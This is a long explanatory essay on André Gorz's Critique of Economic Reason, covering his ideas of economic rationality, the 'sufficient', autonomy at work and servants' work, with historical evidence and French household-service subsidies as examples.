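# André Gorz's Critique of Economic Reason: work, free time and the limits of the market

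## The book and what Gorz means by economic reason

*Critique of Economic Reason* is a work of social philosophy about paid work, free time and the limits of economic calculation. The French philosopher and journalist André Gorz published it in Paris in 1988 as *Métamorphoses du travail*, and Verso published an English translation in London in 1989. Gorz argues that calculating for maximum efficiency suits some activities and damages others. He also argues that saving labour through automation is worthwhile only if the time saved becomes free time for everyone.

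Gorz, who died in 2007, came to economics from philosophy. He started from the existentialism of Jean-Paul Sartre, with whom he worked on the review *Les Temps Modernes*, and kept from it the conviction that a person is always more than the sum of their social roles. From Marx he took the problem of alienation, in which people together produce a world that none of them intended and that then governs them. From Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial institutions, he took the contrast between autonomy and heteronomy, roughly between what people direct themselves and what an organisation directs from outside. He also spent almost twenty years as an economic journalist at the *Nouvel Observateur*, under the name Michel Bosquet. Fourel and Gollain (2014), in *André Gorz*, quote his remark that the British thought him an heir to Sartre, the Germans a descendant of the Frankfurt School and the French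 a disciple of Illich.

The book has three parts. Part I traces how "work" in the modern sense, an activity that other people demand, define and pay for, arose with industry (p. 13 of the Verso edition), and explains why Gorz no longer believes in the future that Marx expected from it. Part II, which shares the English edition's title, presents the theory of economic reason and sorts activities by whether calculation suits them. Part III sets out policies for shorter working hours. An appendix addressed to trade unionists and other left-wing activists summarises the practical case.

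### What is the saved time for?

Gorz begins with an October 1986 article in *Le Monde* by the French politician Lionel Stoléru, who wrote that new technology was destroying jobs on a huge scale while allowing firms to produce more with less human effort. Stoléru added that the savings would pay the displaced workers to do something else, "if only in leisure activities" (p. 2). Gorz welcomes the admission that automation saves hours across society and not just in single firms. He answers those who denied this in a note with West German figures for the volume of work, the total hours worked in an economy in a year. But he objects to the new jobs that the savings would fund.

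The new jobs might be in services that replace housework, such as fast food. A person on an average wage will buy such a service only if an hour of free time costs less than an hour's pay, so the service has to take less labour than it saves (p. 4). Society then has even more spare time, without having decided how to use it. If the service takes as much labour as it saves, it makes sense only for buyers who earn considerably more than the people who serve them, and Gorz calls this servants' work. Jobs in leisure don't solve the problem either, because people at leisure want to spend time rather than save it. Gorz thinks Stoléru therefore leaves open the question of "what meaning we wish to give this new-found free time" (p. 4).

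The rest of the debate is about three ways to use productivity gains. Many socialists hoped to use them to improve work itself, by making jobs so skilled and self-directed that people would do them as free activity. Stoléru proposes more paid services, while Gorz wants to cut everybody's working hours.

### From the vegetable patch to the balance sheet

Gorz uses "economic rationality" to mean deciding by calculation how to get the most measurable output from the least time, labour and capital. Chapter 9 develops the idea from the example of a smallholder who feeds a family, a donkey and two goats from one patch of land and cuts firewood from the hedges (p. 109). The smallholder works sensibly but does not calculate, and lets the work take as long as it needs. Working a bit harder might bring a better dinner, or working faster an earlier evening, but the smallholder weighs such things by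 feel, because the same person makes the effort and enjoys the result.

Once the grower sells the crop, they have to ask whether potatoes would pay better than green vegetables, whether a motor cultivator would cover its cost within two seasons, and whether to buy a circular saw and earn the money back by cutting the neighbours' wood. Answering each question requires calculating income per hour, and whether the grower likes growing onions no longer matters (p. 110).

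The pressure to count every hour comes with free competition among producers who have no ties to one another, not with the market alone. Under such competition, a grower who ignores a better machine soon cannot make a living from the crop. Until the eighteenth century, however, guilds set prices and the techniques their members could use, so a craftsman could sell everything he made and still have no reason to work faster than his neighbour (p. 111).

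The last step is the loss of any stopping point. The smallholder can stop when the woodshed is full, but a firm that measures its success by profit has no such point, because any profit could be larger. Gorz remarks that accountants have categories for "more" and "less" but none for "enough" (p. 112). He calls the missing category the sufficient, meaning the level at which people judge that they have enough and prefer to stop working. He considers it a cultural category rather than an economic one because no calculation yields it.

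His main illustration comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (p. 111). A farm worker paid 1 mark an acre mows 2½ acres a day and earns 2½ marks. His employer, wanting the harvest in quickly, raises the rate to 1.25 marks. At his old pace the man would now earn a little over 3 marks, and with 3 acres, which he could easily manage, he would earn 3.75. Instead he mows 2 acres, a fifth less than before, collects his usual 2½ marks and stops. He mows only enough to earn that amount, which also explains why employers in Weber's account tried the opposite policy of cutting the rate. At 0.8 marks an acre, the same man would have to mow more than 3 acres to earn the same money.

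An economist could explain the mower's choice by saying that he values both money and rest, and beyond 2½ marks he values rest more. Textbooks call this a backward-bending labour supply curve. Gorz can accept this description, because a man who weighs money against rest is not maximising a measurable output. But it counts against Gorz's stronger claim that quantitative measurement "inherently admits of no principle of self-limitation" (p. 113), because people can count carefully and still stop. Gorz's first chapter gives an example from Weber. The cloth merchants of the early nineteenth century kept rational accounts, yet did business for five or six hours a day and spent much of the rest in the tavern (pp. 16-17). This easy routine ended when some young man from one of the merchant families, often with a few thousand marks borrowed from relations, began to supervise his weavers closely,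 court customers and sell cheap in large quantities, so that the others had to copy him or go out of business.

So competition caused the change here, and calculation had long been harmless. Gorz disagrees, insisting that the drive to expand belongs to economic rationality itself and that capitalism only removed the customs and religious rules that had restrained it (pp. 121-122). The merchants' case fits his account too, since tradition had kept their hours short. But it does not support the idea that anyone who starts counting will lose the sense of having enough.

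Gorz continues that once firms have to grow, they need customers whose wants grow as fast as output. People who could choose their own hours would not have been such customers, because as wages rose, more and more of them would have chosen to work less instead of earning more. Employers did not offer that choice, and unions seldom pressed for it because workers content with less pay weaken the case for a pay rise (pp. 115-116).

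### A crisis of one kind of reason

Gorz thinks people in industrial society have reasoned too little. They have applied reason to the means of production but left its purpose to a "quasi-religious" faith that growth would free humanity from want and injustice. On the first page, he disagrees with the writers he calls post-modernists, who took the troubles of industrial society as the end of modernity and a defeat for Reason. He wants people to examine the purpose of production as critically as they examine costs, not to return to village life. That examination includes finding where calculation does not belong. A calculation cannot settle where it belongs, because someone must first judge that it measures what matters (p. 127).

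This position rests on Weber's premise that one may "rationalize life from fundamentally different basic points of view" (p. 18). A monk who orders his day around prayer and a manufacturer who orders his around unit costs are both methodical. If there are several ways of being rational, someone can refuse the manufacturer's way when caring for a child or a sick person without giving up on reason. Weber also saw something irrational in the manufacturer, a man who "exists for the sake of his business, instead of the reverse".

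Gorz draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to consider what lies beyond work. He uses her account of ancient Greece, where labour for the necessities of life belonged to the household and shut people out of citizenship, to show that paid work has not always been what makes someone a member of society (pp. 14-15). Greek citizens were free because slaves and wives did this labour for them, and Gorz sees a milder form of that arrangement returning in household services. He also takes from Arendt the fear, present throughout the introduction, of "a society of laborers without labor" that has forgotten what it wanted the freedom for (pp. 7-8). He disagrees with her claim that Marx contradicts himself about labour, because he finds the ambivalence in industrial labour itself, which masters nature but cripples the people who do it (p. 20).

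### Did workers stop at enough?

Gorz generalizes from the example of the mower, claiming that people who are free to set their own level of need and effort "tend then spontaneously to limit their needs" (p. 111). He adds that the first factories went bankrupt mainly because workers would not put in a full day, day after day (p. 21). Historians of work have since strongly criticized these historical claims.

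Griffin points out in *Work and Leisure* that the classic reports of workers who quit once they had enough come from men with a stake in low wages, such as the merchant Josiah Child and the philosopher Bernard Mandeville. Gorz's evidence has the same problem, since he quotes an author on the wool trade who thought a cut in wages would be "a national blessing" (p. 21). In workers' autobiographies, Griffin finds people short of work. Edward Barlow, born near Manchester in 1642, worked by the day when neighbours needed him and was otherwise "always in want". When pay was good, responses differed. George Calladine, a teenage knitter with nobody to support, idled away the start of the week, while weavers with families often worked longer to earn all they could. Few workers wrote such memoirs, and hardly any women did, but those that survive undermine the claim that workers generally preferred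 rest.

In their 2010 working paper *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, Allen and Weisdorf in effect used the mower's arithmetic as a test. They priced a fixed basket of bread, beer, meat, fuel and other basics for an English household and divided the cost by a labourer's daily wage. This gave the number of days he would work if he earned only enough to buy the basket, which they compared with independent estimates of days actually worked. For farm labourers the two agree fairly well. The basket took about 150 days a year in the middle of the fifteenth century, some 300 soon after 1600 and 391 in 1818, when no man could have earned it alone. For London builders the two diverge. Between 1600 and 1750 the basket fell from about 275 days of their work to 140, but on Allen and Weisdorf's reading they worked more and more, until they were working twice as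 many days as the basket required.

This helps Gorz less than it seems to. A labourer who works just long enough to feed his family may be content or may be poor, and Allen and Weisdorf attribute the longer farm year to hardship for most of the period. Only the fifteenth century, with its high wages and short working year, resembles the mower's case, and for that century they have a single independent figure, 165 days for farming miners in Somerset in 1433. The London result has a different weakness. Most estimates of actual working days before 1750 come from estate and household accounts around England. Stephenson, who has worked on the records of St Paul's Cathedral, reports in *Industriousness and precarity* (2025) that one mason's team there worked about 45 per cent fewer days in winter than in summer, and that builders were often on a site only three or four days a week. She does think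 it well established that early factory workers were not always willing to keep regular hours, so part of Gorz's claim still holds.

The most direct challenge comes from Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues (2025), in *Rhythms of Work*, a chapter of their book on early modern England. They collected thousands of passing mentions of work in court and coroners' records from 1500 to 1700, such as someone milking or carting wheat when an incident happened. Mondays were busier than Tuesdays, so there is no sign of "St Monday", the day off that craftsmen supposedly took. Even Sundays had almost as many tasks as Wednesdays. The method counts tasks, not hours, so it cannot show how hard any one person worked, but the results make it hard to believe that people in the countryside had much leisure.

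Gorz's best reply is to concede the point about leisure but maintain that workers controlled their own time. Many of those tasks were what he calls work-for-oneself, unpaid work that benefits the people who do it and their household. The mower who went home after 2 acres may well have had a cow to see to, but he was still refusing to sell more of his day. Whittle and colleagues support this view in the book's *Conclusion*. Other historians have found that the working year grew longer, and *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) even credits an "Industrious Revolution" with starting modern growth. Whittle and colleagues ask whether labourers were doing more work in total or only more paid work. They suspect that wage labour replaced independent work on small farms and in workshops, and that it may have been more productive because it took control away from the worker. Eighteenth-century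 supporters of enclosure accused people who lived partly off common land of "lazy industry", which is how households that set their own hours look to people who want to hire them.

This reply has a weakness, because people who control their time may also decide that they want more. De Vries (2008), in *The Industrious Revolution*, argues that households worked harder in the long eighteenth century chiefly because there were new things they wanted to buy. These households were free to choose their hours. Gorz allows that the level of the sufficient "may clearly vary over time" (p. 111), which preserves the concept but leaves little of the idea of a spontaneous limit.

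Gorz's stronger evidence is a modern account by Charly Boyadjian, who worked in a French shoe factory in the 1970s. At first the men worked forty-eight hours a week and readily volunteered for Sundays as well (pp. 117-118). Then a slump cut the week to forty hours and, a month later, to thirty-two, and pay fell by about a quarter. Quite soon only one or two of the men minded, and managers had difficulty finding anyone to work Sundays at triple pay. This is one man's account of one factory, and the men came to prefer the shorter week only after it was imposed on them.

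## Can paid work become free activity?

The men in Boyadjian's shoe factory came to like having more time away from their jobs. Many socialists instead wanted to change the jobs themselves so that people would do them as free activity. Gorz thinks this hope still drives the traditional left (p. 25), and he spends most of Part I arguing that large-scale production cannot fulfil it.

### From Marx to the robotised factory

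Marx expressed this hope most ambitiously in *The German Ideology*, written with Friedrich Engels in 1845-46. He knew that factory labour stunted workers, but he thought it also prepared them to run production together. Artisans had their own tools and trade, and met other producers only in the market. Factory workers had no trade to protect and already worked side by side, so they had good reason to take over production as a whole and organise it by agreement (pp. 24-26). Each of them would then treat society's entire output as a personal task, and labour would become what Marx called "self-activity".

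Marx later became more cautious. In the third volume of *Capital*, he argues that freedom begins only where necessary labour stops, and that machines allow everyone to do just a little of that labour (p. 165). But Gorz says Marxists still wanted to transform work first, because they expected transformed work to produce people who would want free time and know what to do with it (p. 95). Anyone who favours shorter hours has to explain who will fight for them, and Marxists could at least point to the people this work would produce.

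The assembly line made it hard to believe that paid work could become free activity. Managers who followed the American engineer Frederick Taylor split each job into timed movements and left workers almost nothing to decide. In 1984, however, several writers argued that automation could reverse this. Robots were taking over the repetitive tasks, and the remaining workers had to spot faults, combine mechanical with electronic skills and divide the work among themselves. No manager could supervise such a team step by step, so firms had to win its loyalty (p. 65).

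The German sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann concluded in *Das Ende der Arbeitsteilung?* that workers could master machines again and practise a trade in the full sense. Gorz finds a similar hope in *The Second Industrial Divide* by the Americans Michael Piore and Charles Sabel (p. 74). Another German sociologist, Oskar Negt, went further, holding that the operator answers to the whole of society and that the job is already political, because one operator's error can have incalculable consequences far beyond the factory (pp. 81-82). If nothing runs without these workers, they can also make others listen. Gorz asks whether they might do as doctors did in the nineteenth century, when treating epidemics led them to take up hygiene and living conditions (p. 75).

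### Why no group of workers can command a bicycle

Gorz's reply starts from the size of modern production. He uses "sphere of heteronomy" for all the specialised activities that people carry out as functions coordinated from outside by an organisation already in place (p. 32). In the postal service, one of his examples, a sorter's hours and procedures have to fit those of thousands of people the sorter will never meet, so they cannot settle these arrangements by talking to one another.

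People can also coordinate without any organisation. On a busy road the drivers together impose an average speed on each driver, though nobody chose it, and Gorz thinks market prices work in the same way (pp. 34-35). A firm or a ministry has a plan and an organisation chart, and uses them to steer people towards a result they may know nothing about. Gorz complains that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas fails to distinguish these two kinds of coordination. Socialists had proposed to replace the market with a plan, but Gorz argues that a plan can govern people from outside just as a market does.

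Organisations get people to play their parts through prescriptions, which are rules backed by penalties, or through incentives such as pay, security and prestige. Only incentives make people do so willingly (p. 35), but a clerk then works for the salary while the ministry pursues a different goal. Soviet planners tried to close this gap by making the plan itself the worker's goal. Under what Gorz calls the Nazarova method, they divided a factory's five-year plan into yearly and weekly plans for every work station and pinned up the daily targets there (p. 40). But a worker alone at one station in a chemical complex of thirty thousand people could read the target without seeing what it contributed to, and had no say in setting it.

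Gorz uses the bicycle to show why a change of ownership would not be enough. He chooses it because it is simple compared with a car or a television (p. 55), but making one still takes tubes, chains, cogs, ball-bearings, tyres and paint, often from factories hundreds of miles apart. Those factories need special machines for drawing wire or cutting cogs, other firms have to build the machines, and schools and research centres have to maintain the knowledge involved. The ball-bearing workers could run their own workshop, enjoy it, and undo Taylor's splitting of jobs by sharing complex tasks as a team, but they would still be making ball-bearings for purposes other people had chosen.

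This is a strong argument against the idea that people could find complete fulfilment in making things together. It is weaker against democratic control of production, because people can decide how many bicycles or cars they want without knowing how to machine a bearing. Gorz accepts this when he calls for political control over the objectives of work (p. 101), and denies only that workers could exercise that control through the work itself.

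Gorz finds support in Marx's notebooks, the *Grundrisse*, where Marx wrote that a hand tool leaves its user independent, while in a system of machines the skill belongs to the machinery and the worker merely watches over it (pp. 53-54). Marx added that this holds only as long as the machinery is capital and the worker a wage-earner. Gorz thinks nothing in Marx's description supports this condition. A refinery worker in a socialist country would face the same pipes and gauges, and the product would have as little to do with the worker's needs.

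### Three tests for the operator

Gorz judges the new jobs by whether they are autonomous. He counts work as autonomous only if the people who do it organise it, freely pursue an aim of their own, and are fulfilled by it (p. 78).

The team in a robotised plant has a fair amount of control over how its work is organised. Its members share out tasks, relieve one another, look after the machines and check quality. But the team's task is set from outside, and computers link its section of the line to all the others. The plant still works like one big machine, with groups instead of individuals as its cogs. Gorz calls this autonomy "in work, not of work" (p. 79), meaning that the team has a real say in how to do the job but no say in what the job is.

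Skilled work in an automated factory is not free activity, because the workers do not choose its aim. A team may look after a few of the operations that go into a cylinder head and never touch the metal. On one engine-block line, the equipment detects variations of a thousandth of a millimetre and automatically removes a bad block (p. 88). Gorz's clearest example comes from textiles (pp. 80-81). Skilled workers with a small workshop can design clothes and adapt programmable machines to make them. If they maintained a row of those machines in a textile mill, they would use all the same technical skills but could not decide what to make.

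Whether the work fulfils people is harder to settle. Gorz grants that an absorbing job is always better than a repetitive one, but he asks whether people end the day richer or poorer as human beings. He describes a fully computerised plant in which three people sit at screens, connected to 1,500 parameters, 200 control circuits and 600 alarms, and go home drained with nothing to show for it (p. 84). Kern and Schumann's account of the chemical industry is less bleak, though the workers in it hardly regard adjusting and maintaining equipment as "real" work. The West German surveys Gorz cites later don't suggest widespread misery either. Four in five employees thought their working conditions had improved over ten years, and nearly half found their work interesting but did not want it to dominate their lives (p. 99). These findings support his picture of the control room less well than his view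 that paid work should take up a smaller part of life.

Gorz answers Negt with the example of another control room, in a nuclear power station. An operator who receives an order to raise the supply cannot stop to ask whether the electricity is worth producing (p. 82). The job consists of following procedures, and the operator has to step back from it to question its purpose. Gorz praises the French union CFDT, which until the early 1980s gave staff at the national electricity company a place to debate nuclear policy as citizens (p. 83). Negt could reply that workers who can cut off the power have more political influence than most citizens. But they get no guidance from the job on what to use that influence for, and they could just as easily use it to protect their own pay.

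Gorz also argues that people whose job is to save labour cannot treat labour as the main source of meaning in life (p. 88). This argument seems to me too hasty.

An engineer can love designing machines that spare other people drudgery, just as a doctor can love curing diseases and still hope for less disease. The argument succeeds only against people who want everyone to find the meaning of life in a job while automation reduces the hours of work available.

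### Who gets the good jobs

The new jobs were also rare. Kern and Schumann themselves counted at most 1,000 workers of the new type among 100,000 at Volkswagen, or three to four times as many if maintenance staff were included (p. 66). They expected the number to rise dramatically but thought these workers would remain a minority.

Gorz draws on *Money and Motivation* (1955), by the American sociologist William Foote Whyte and colleagues, to explain why good jobs for some may go with bad jobs for others. When managers trusted workers to organise themselves and gave them a share of the results, productivity in some firms rose by 20 per cent a year for several years (p. 64). Eventually sales could not keep up, management cut jobs, and the workers decided that their cooperation had been a swindle. Large Japanese firms avoided this by promising jobs for life, but they could do so only because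 subcontractors hired and dismissed people as demand changed. In 1987 about a quarter of Japanese employees had such a guarantee (p. 65). Gorz calls the result a dual society, split between people in secure, well-paid jobs and people who are unemployed, casually employed or serving the first group.

In 1986 Wolfgang Lecher, a researcher at the German trade unions' research institute, forecast that in the 1990s 25 per cent of the workforce would belong to a stable core with skills their firm relied on, and another 25 per cent would have steady but less skilled jobs around it. The remaining 50 per cent would have insecure or occasional work (p. 67). Gorz supports the forecast with British figures. The number of people in temporary or part-time work or doing odd jobs rose from under seven million in 1981 to eight million in 1985. That was a third of the working population, or close to half with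 the unemployed included.

These figures are weak evidence for Lecher's forecast, because they group a part-time teacher on a permanent contract with a casual labourer and cannot show that new technology caused the increase. A fair check would count insecure jobs separately from part-time ones. The forecast matters for Gorz's charge that praise of skilled work flatters a privileged minority and lets it blame the unemployed for their position (pp. 69-70). It does not affect the three tests, because a plant operator would have no more say over the product even if everybody had a job like that.

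### Free time can change work

Gorz writes that it would be wrong to imagine "a clear-cut separation" between work and the freedom found outside it (p. 93). He has often been read as saying that work is hopeless and that freedom exists only outside it, an idea he blames in a note on "hasty readers", citing Boyadjian, the shoe worker, against it (p. 102). He thinks people who have more time for other things become harder to please at work and no longer put up with stupefying tasks or bullying supervisors. He therefore expects free time to come first and lead to better jobs, the reverse of the order Marxists expected. The influence also runs the other way, since a little independence at work makes people notice how much they lack (p. 98).

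Gorz does treat autonomous activities as distinct, because people choose them freely and do them for their own sake. His example is a group of neighbours who build a wood-fired oven and bake together, although they could buy cheap bread nearby (p. 168). A remote community that has to bake all its own bread may carve patterns on the loaves and celebrate when they come out of the oven, but it cannot decide to skip the baking.

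In his 1988 book, Gorz calls the idea of a "dual economy" with a convivial sector "a nonsense" (p. 169). If people had to live on what they baked or knitted, they would no longer be free to stop. This makes one common summary of his position misleading. Sobel (2021), in *Le dernier Gorz et la critique de la valeur*, describes a "dual model" in Gorz's books of the 1980s, with planned industry producing the essentials in short hours and a local, fairly self-sufficient sector outside the market. That is accurate only as a description of how people would divide their time.

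### Institutions and employers

In *Écologie et émancipation* (2013), Bernard Perret objects to this whole way of thinking about freedom. He argues that Gorz sets the individual directly against society and treats school, law, family and work as obstacles, so that only revolt can free anyone. But people have to learn to be citizens, and French governments set up republican schools partly for that purpose. Gorz also remarks that in autonomous activity the end is reflected in the means, and Perret responds that this standard would rule out any division of labour or complex technology.

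The second complaint does not apply, at least to this book. Gorz uses the standard to describe what people do in their free time, and he insists that a complex society cannot do without heteronomous work (p. 93). Sobel likewise stresses that, for Gorz, people can shrink the sphere of heteronomy but never abolish it. Gorz also followed Sartre in holding that social conditions form each person, who can still take some distance from them, as Gollain (2018) explains in *André Gorz, philosophe anticapitaliste, critique du travail et précurseur de l'écologie politique*.

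Perret has a point about institutions, though. Gorz no longer expects the working class to bring about a society of free time. He says that the political will for it can draw on no class interest, tradition or norm and has to rely on itself (p. 96). This leaves unclear where people would learn to want such a society. A few pages later he recalls that the labour movement grew out of mutual-aid and self-education associations (p. 101). Those associations were institutions that taught their members to want something new.

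Sergio Labate, in *La fine del lavoro e i paradossi dell'autonomia. Attualità di André Gorz*, argues that autonomy has become a means of domination. He points to Italy's many nominally self-employed workers, known as "partite Iva" after their tax registration. At best, these workers choose, alone, how, when and where others will exploit them. If employers can offer this kind of autonomy, "autonomy" is a doubtful name for the alternative to paid work.

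Gorz anticipated part of this. He describes the talk of "human resources" as a calculation by employers, who needed the loyalty of skilled workers and wanted to detach them from the unions (p. 68). He also writes that the autonomy of an activity dictated by necessity remains "purely formal" (p. 166), a passage Labate himself quotes. *Travail et subjectivité chez André Gorz* (Gollain, 2020) shows that Gorz went further in his later books. Firms that sell knowledge and personal service depend on their workers' initiative. Managers can't simply order this initiative, so they have to steer it without crippling it, and employees can always hold something back. Gorz therefore saw autonomy at work as something workers and employers fight over, and he did not expect it to become freedom without a political struggle.

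Labate has two further doubts. One is that talk of "higher activities" in free time reflects a philosopher's taste for contemplation, but the example of the neighbours with their oven is a fair answer to that. The other, more serious doubt is that a highly trained worker on short contracts may see that the job is not the whole of life and still depend on it for rent and social standing. Gorz concedes the underlying point when he says that activities can be autonomous only if people's necessities "are secured for them elsewhere" (pp. 168-169). A freelance designer with no other income does not meet that condition, even if she is free to arrange her own day.

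## Which activities should not be run for pay and productivity?

Even if paid work cannot become free activity, people can still decide how much of life to turn into paid work. In chapter 11, Gorz raises the issue through a 1980 Finnish survey, which the feminist writer Hilkka Pietilä cited to show how much economists leave out. The average family did 7.2 hours of unpaid work a day, and at the wages of local-authority home helps, families' unpaid work was worth 42 per cent of gross national product (p. 135). Gorz asks where such accounting should stop. By the same reasoning, a mother could charge a night nurse's rate for sitting up with her sick child, and a grandmother could charge the confectioner's price for a birthday cake (p. 136).

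### Four conditions

Gorz thinks calculation suits an activity if it creates something useful, people do it in order to sell it, they do it in the public sphere, and they can measure the time it takes and try to shorten it (pp. 138-139). Work is "public" in this sense if it has a recognised price and status, and the worker can do it for any number of customers without a personal tie to them, regardless of whether the state owns the enterprise. Gorz assesses the four kinds of paid activity against these conditions as follows.

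| Paid activity | Useful | For sale | In public | Measured for productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid work | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Servants' work | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Care and assistance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prostitution | yes | yes | no | yes |

A plumber's work meets all the criteria, and so does a cannery worker's. Gorz values such jobs for more than their output. A farmer's daughter who leaves home for a cannery may do much the same tasks as before, but on the farm her duties to the family had no limit. At the cannery, a contract defines what she owes and when she has finished, and it makes her "as capable as anyone else" in the eyes of strangers (p. 140). Gorz therefore considers access to paid work part of citizenship.

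Servants' work gets a "no" because, Gorz argues, the customers could have done the job equally well in the same time, even though a clean floor is useful whoever washes it. His example is the shoeshiner, whose customer sits in the chair for longer than he would need to polish his own shoes, and pays for the pleasure of being served (p. 141).

### Cheaper goods and new servants

Edmond Maire, who led the CFDT, explained in 1987 how automation would fund the kind of new jobs that Stoléru had promised. It would make industrial goods cheaper, and the money households saved on them, together with future growth, would pay for neighbourhood services with "millions of jobs" (p. 6).

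Gorz replies that prices fall because firms pay fewer wages. The gains go to people who still have good jobs, and the others end up serving them, which again produces a dual society. He notes that servants made up 14 per cent of the British working population between 1851 and 1911 (p. 7). Service companies now employ many of the people who do similar work, but he thinks this changes little.

This reply is incomplete. Cheaper goods also help people on low wages, and households may spend what they save on a plumber rather than a servant. To show that the new jobs will be servants' jobs, Gorz must again compare the hours a service takes with the hours it saves (pp. 155-157).

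Suppose a buyer who earns 40 an hour pays a cleaner 10 an hour for two hours. The bill is 20, or half an hour of the buyer's pay, so the buyer gains an hour and a half. But the cleaning still takes two hours of someone's time, so society as a whole saves none. If both earned 40, the buyer would have to work two hours to pay for two hours of cleaning, and might as well do the cleaning himself or herself.

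More generally, suppose the buyer would need *h* hours for a task and the worker needs *k*. If the buyer earns *w* an hour and the worker charges *p*, the buyer must work *k* × *p*/*w* hours to pay for the service, and gains time whenever that is less than *h*. Society gains time only if *k* is less than *h*. With equal pay the two conditions are the same, so people would buy only services that save labour. Gorz says personal services can develop only where inequality is growing (p. 156), but by this arithmetic pay need only be unequal.

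Gorz's objection to paid cleaning does not apply when specialisation saves time. If a well-equipped cleaner does in one hour what would take the customer two, society saves an hour, and the customer gains even if both earn the same wage. Gorz accepts this, and counts cleaning firms that combine skill with efficient machines among the economically rational activities (p. 138). His objection therefore covers only cleaning that takes the cleaner as long as it would have taken the customer.

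Economists have a harder objection, which is that if the buyer works during the two free hours, they earn 80 and pay out 20. Society has saved no hours but has produced more, and Gorz defines economic rationality as producing the most from a given amount of labour. He answers that buyers use much of the time for their own comfort, that they are not irreplaceable every minute of the day, and that a servant's job keeps the servant from learning anything more skilled (pp. 6, 141). The last point is the strongest. A graduate who delivers pizzas may earn a quarter of the customer's wage because the customer got the good job, in which case the wage gap does not measure what each of them could do. How far this holds depends on how many people could learn the better-paid work.

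Some people also prefer cleaning to the other jobs open to them. They would lose something if the job disappeared, even though their preference doesn't show that society saves any time. The French sociologist Robert Castel (2013), in *Salariat ou revenu d'existence ?*, agrees with Gorz that new forms of domestic service are harmful, but argues that Gorz underrates what employment gives people once it comes with labour law and social insurance. A cleaner with fixed duties and sick pay depends much less on a customer's goodwill. But better pay for cleaners narrows the income gap that makes hiring them attractive, unless somebody else pays part of the bill.

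### Who buys household services in France

French taxpayers subsidize household services through a tax reduction introduced in 1991, three years after Gorz's book. According to the Assemblée nationale, legislators first wanted to reduce undeclared work and help women to have jobs, and in 2005 they made job creation a priority. Households can now claim back half of the first 12,000 euros they spend each year.

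Lomonaco, Lourette and Chevenot (2024), in *Services à la personne*, examined tax returns for 2022 at the French economy ministry. About 12 per cent of tax households declared personal and household services, ranging from 3 per cent in the poorest tenth to 31 per cent in the richest. Among people aged 30 to 49, the relative gap was wider, at 1.7 and 26 per cent. Cleaning made up 59 per cent of spending in the richest tenth, while the poorest households spent more than half on help for frail older people and people with disabilities.

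The figures for working-age buyers fit Gorz's account well. But people aged 65 and over made up 56 per cent of all users, and many of them may no longer be able to do the work themselves. Gorz reserves the term "servants' work" for jobs that customers have the time and strength to do themselves (p. 141), so his criticism may not apply to a large part of the sector.

The subsidy also changes Gorz's calculation. Lomonaco and colleagues calculate that public money covered 54 per cent of the cost of everyday services such as cleaning and gardening in 2021. Households that employed the worker directly paid, on average, about 8 per cent less than the worker's net wage. A buyer on the same net wage as the cleaner could therefore get two hours of cleaning for about 1 hour 50 minutes of pay. Other ways of hiring cost more, and across all of them buyers paid 17 per cent above the net wage. So the trade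 no longer strictly requires inequality, though society still saves no labour and taxpayers cover the difference.

Whether the tax credit creates many jobs is disputed. In *Crédit d'impôt emploi à domicile*, the deputy Tiffany Joncour praises it, much as Maire might have done, for supporting local jobs that firms can hardly move abroad. The employers' federation Fédésap (2024) counts 1.3 million home workers and says that each euro of credit brings in 1.19 euros of revenue, but it counts indirect benefits as broadly as it can and has an obvious interest in the result. LegiFiscal's *Cour des comptes : remise en cause du soutien de l'Etat aux services* (2024) reports that the national audit office found state support rising while activity stagnated. Proposals to trim the credit have had little success. In October 2025 the deputy Daubié proposed, in *Amendement N°I-2034*, to exclude gardening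 and sports coaching, but then withdrew the amendment.

The better defence of the credit comes from Gorz's own account of paid work. A cleaner with a declared job has the public contract that Gorz thought important for the farmer's daughter. Undeclared work fell by about five percentage points between 2011 and 2017, to around 20 per cent of the sector, and Lomonaco and colleagues cite labour ministry researchers who think the wider credit may have helped. Declared jobs may still be poor. In *Capitalisme, socialisme, écologie* (1991), Gorz describes the new service jobs as often part-time or insecure, with few prospects, and held largely by women.

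Delivery platforms raise the same issues, since Gorz was already writing about young people who brought hot croissants and pizzas to the door (p. 6). Granter and Aroles (2023), in *Crisis and Utopia*, credit him with foreseeing the gig economy, mainly because he saw insecure work spreading. They also quote his 1985 warning that people shut out of good jobs would compete "to sell domestic or sexual services" to the well paid. But a delivery is not servants' work just because the rider's contract is insecure. A rider who fetches one pizza makes the trip the customer would have made, while one who carries six orders on one round replaces six trips. In the second case, Gorz would have to object to the pay and the insecurity, not to wasted time.

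### Care, sex and childbearing

Care creates something useful, but Gorz argues that no one can measure its productivity. A home help who visits more people in a day may help each of them less. He extends the point to firefighters and police officers, who are most effective when they have nothing to do and should never gain from a fire or a riot (pp. 142-143).

Gorz's main example is the French practice of paying doctors for each treatment (pp. 143-144). The health insurance system can pay this way only if it has a list of standard treatments, so the doctor's first task is to fit the patient to the list. Laboratory tests and prescriptions replace talking with patients and examining them. Doctors also earn more for each extra patient, so patients have reason to wonder whether the doctor is acting in their interest. Gorz gives no figures for these effects, but the incentive he describes is real.

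This is an argument against paying by the item, and paying a salary would answer it. Gorz half accepts this when he says that money should enable doctors to practise but not be their reason for doing so. A page later he goes further and says that volunteers do caring work best (p. 145). He imagines people giving care through mutual-aid networks alongside twenty to thirty hours of paid work a week. His claim about volunteers does not follow from what he says about doctors, since a salaried nurse can be as devoted as a neighbour and knows more about medicine. Care at home also need not depend on what the patient can afford. According to FHF (2026), the French federation of public hospitals, public spending on home help and care for older and disabled people comes to at least 16.1 billion euros, and users pay 1.26 billion.

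With prostitution, Gorz objects to the sale itself (pp. 146-149). A physiotherapist also works on a client's body, but she decides on the treatment, and her technique keeps a distance between them. The prostitute's client decides what he wants and expects her to be personally involved. Money cannot buy that involvement, so she simulates it and tries to treat her body as an instrument separate from herself. Gorz believes she cannot succeed, because nobody can hand over their body without being involved themselves. He argues from philosophy alone and cites no testimony from people who sell sex, though his claim is about their experience.

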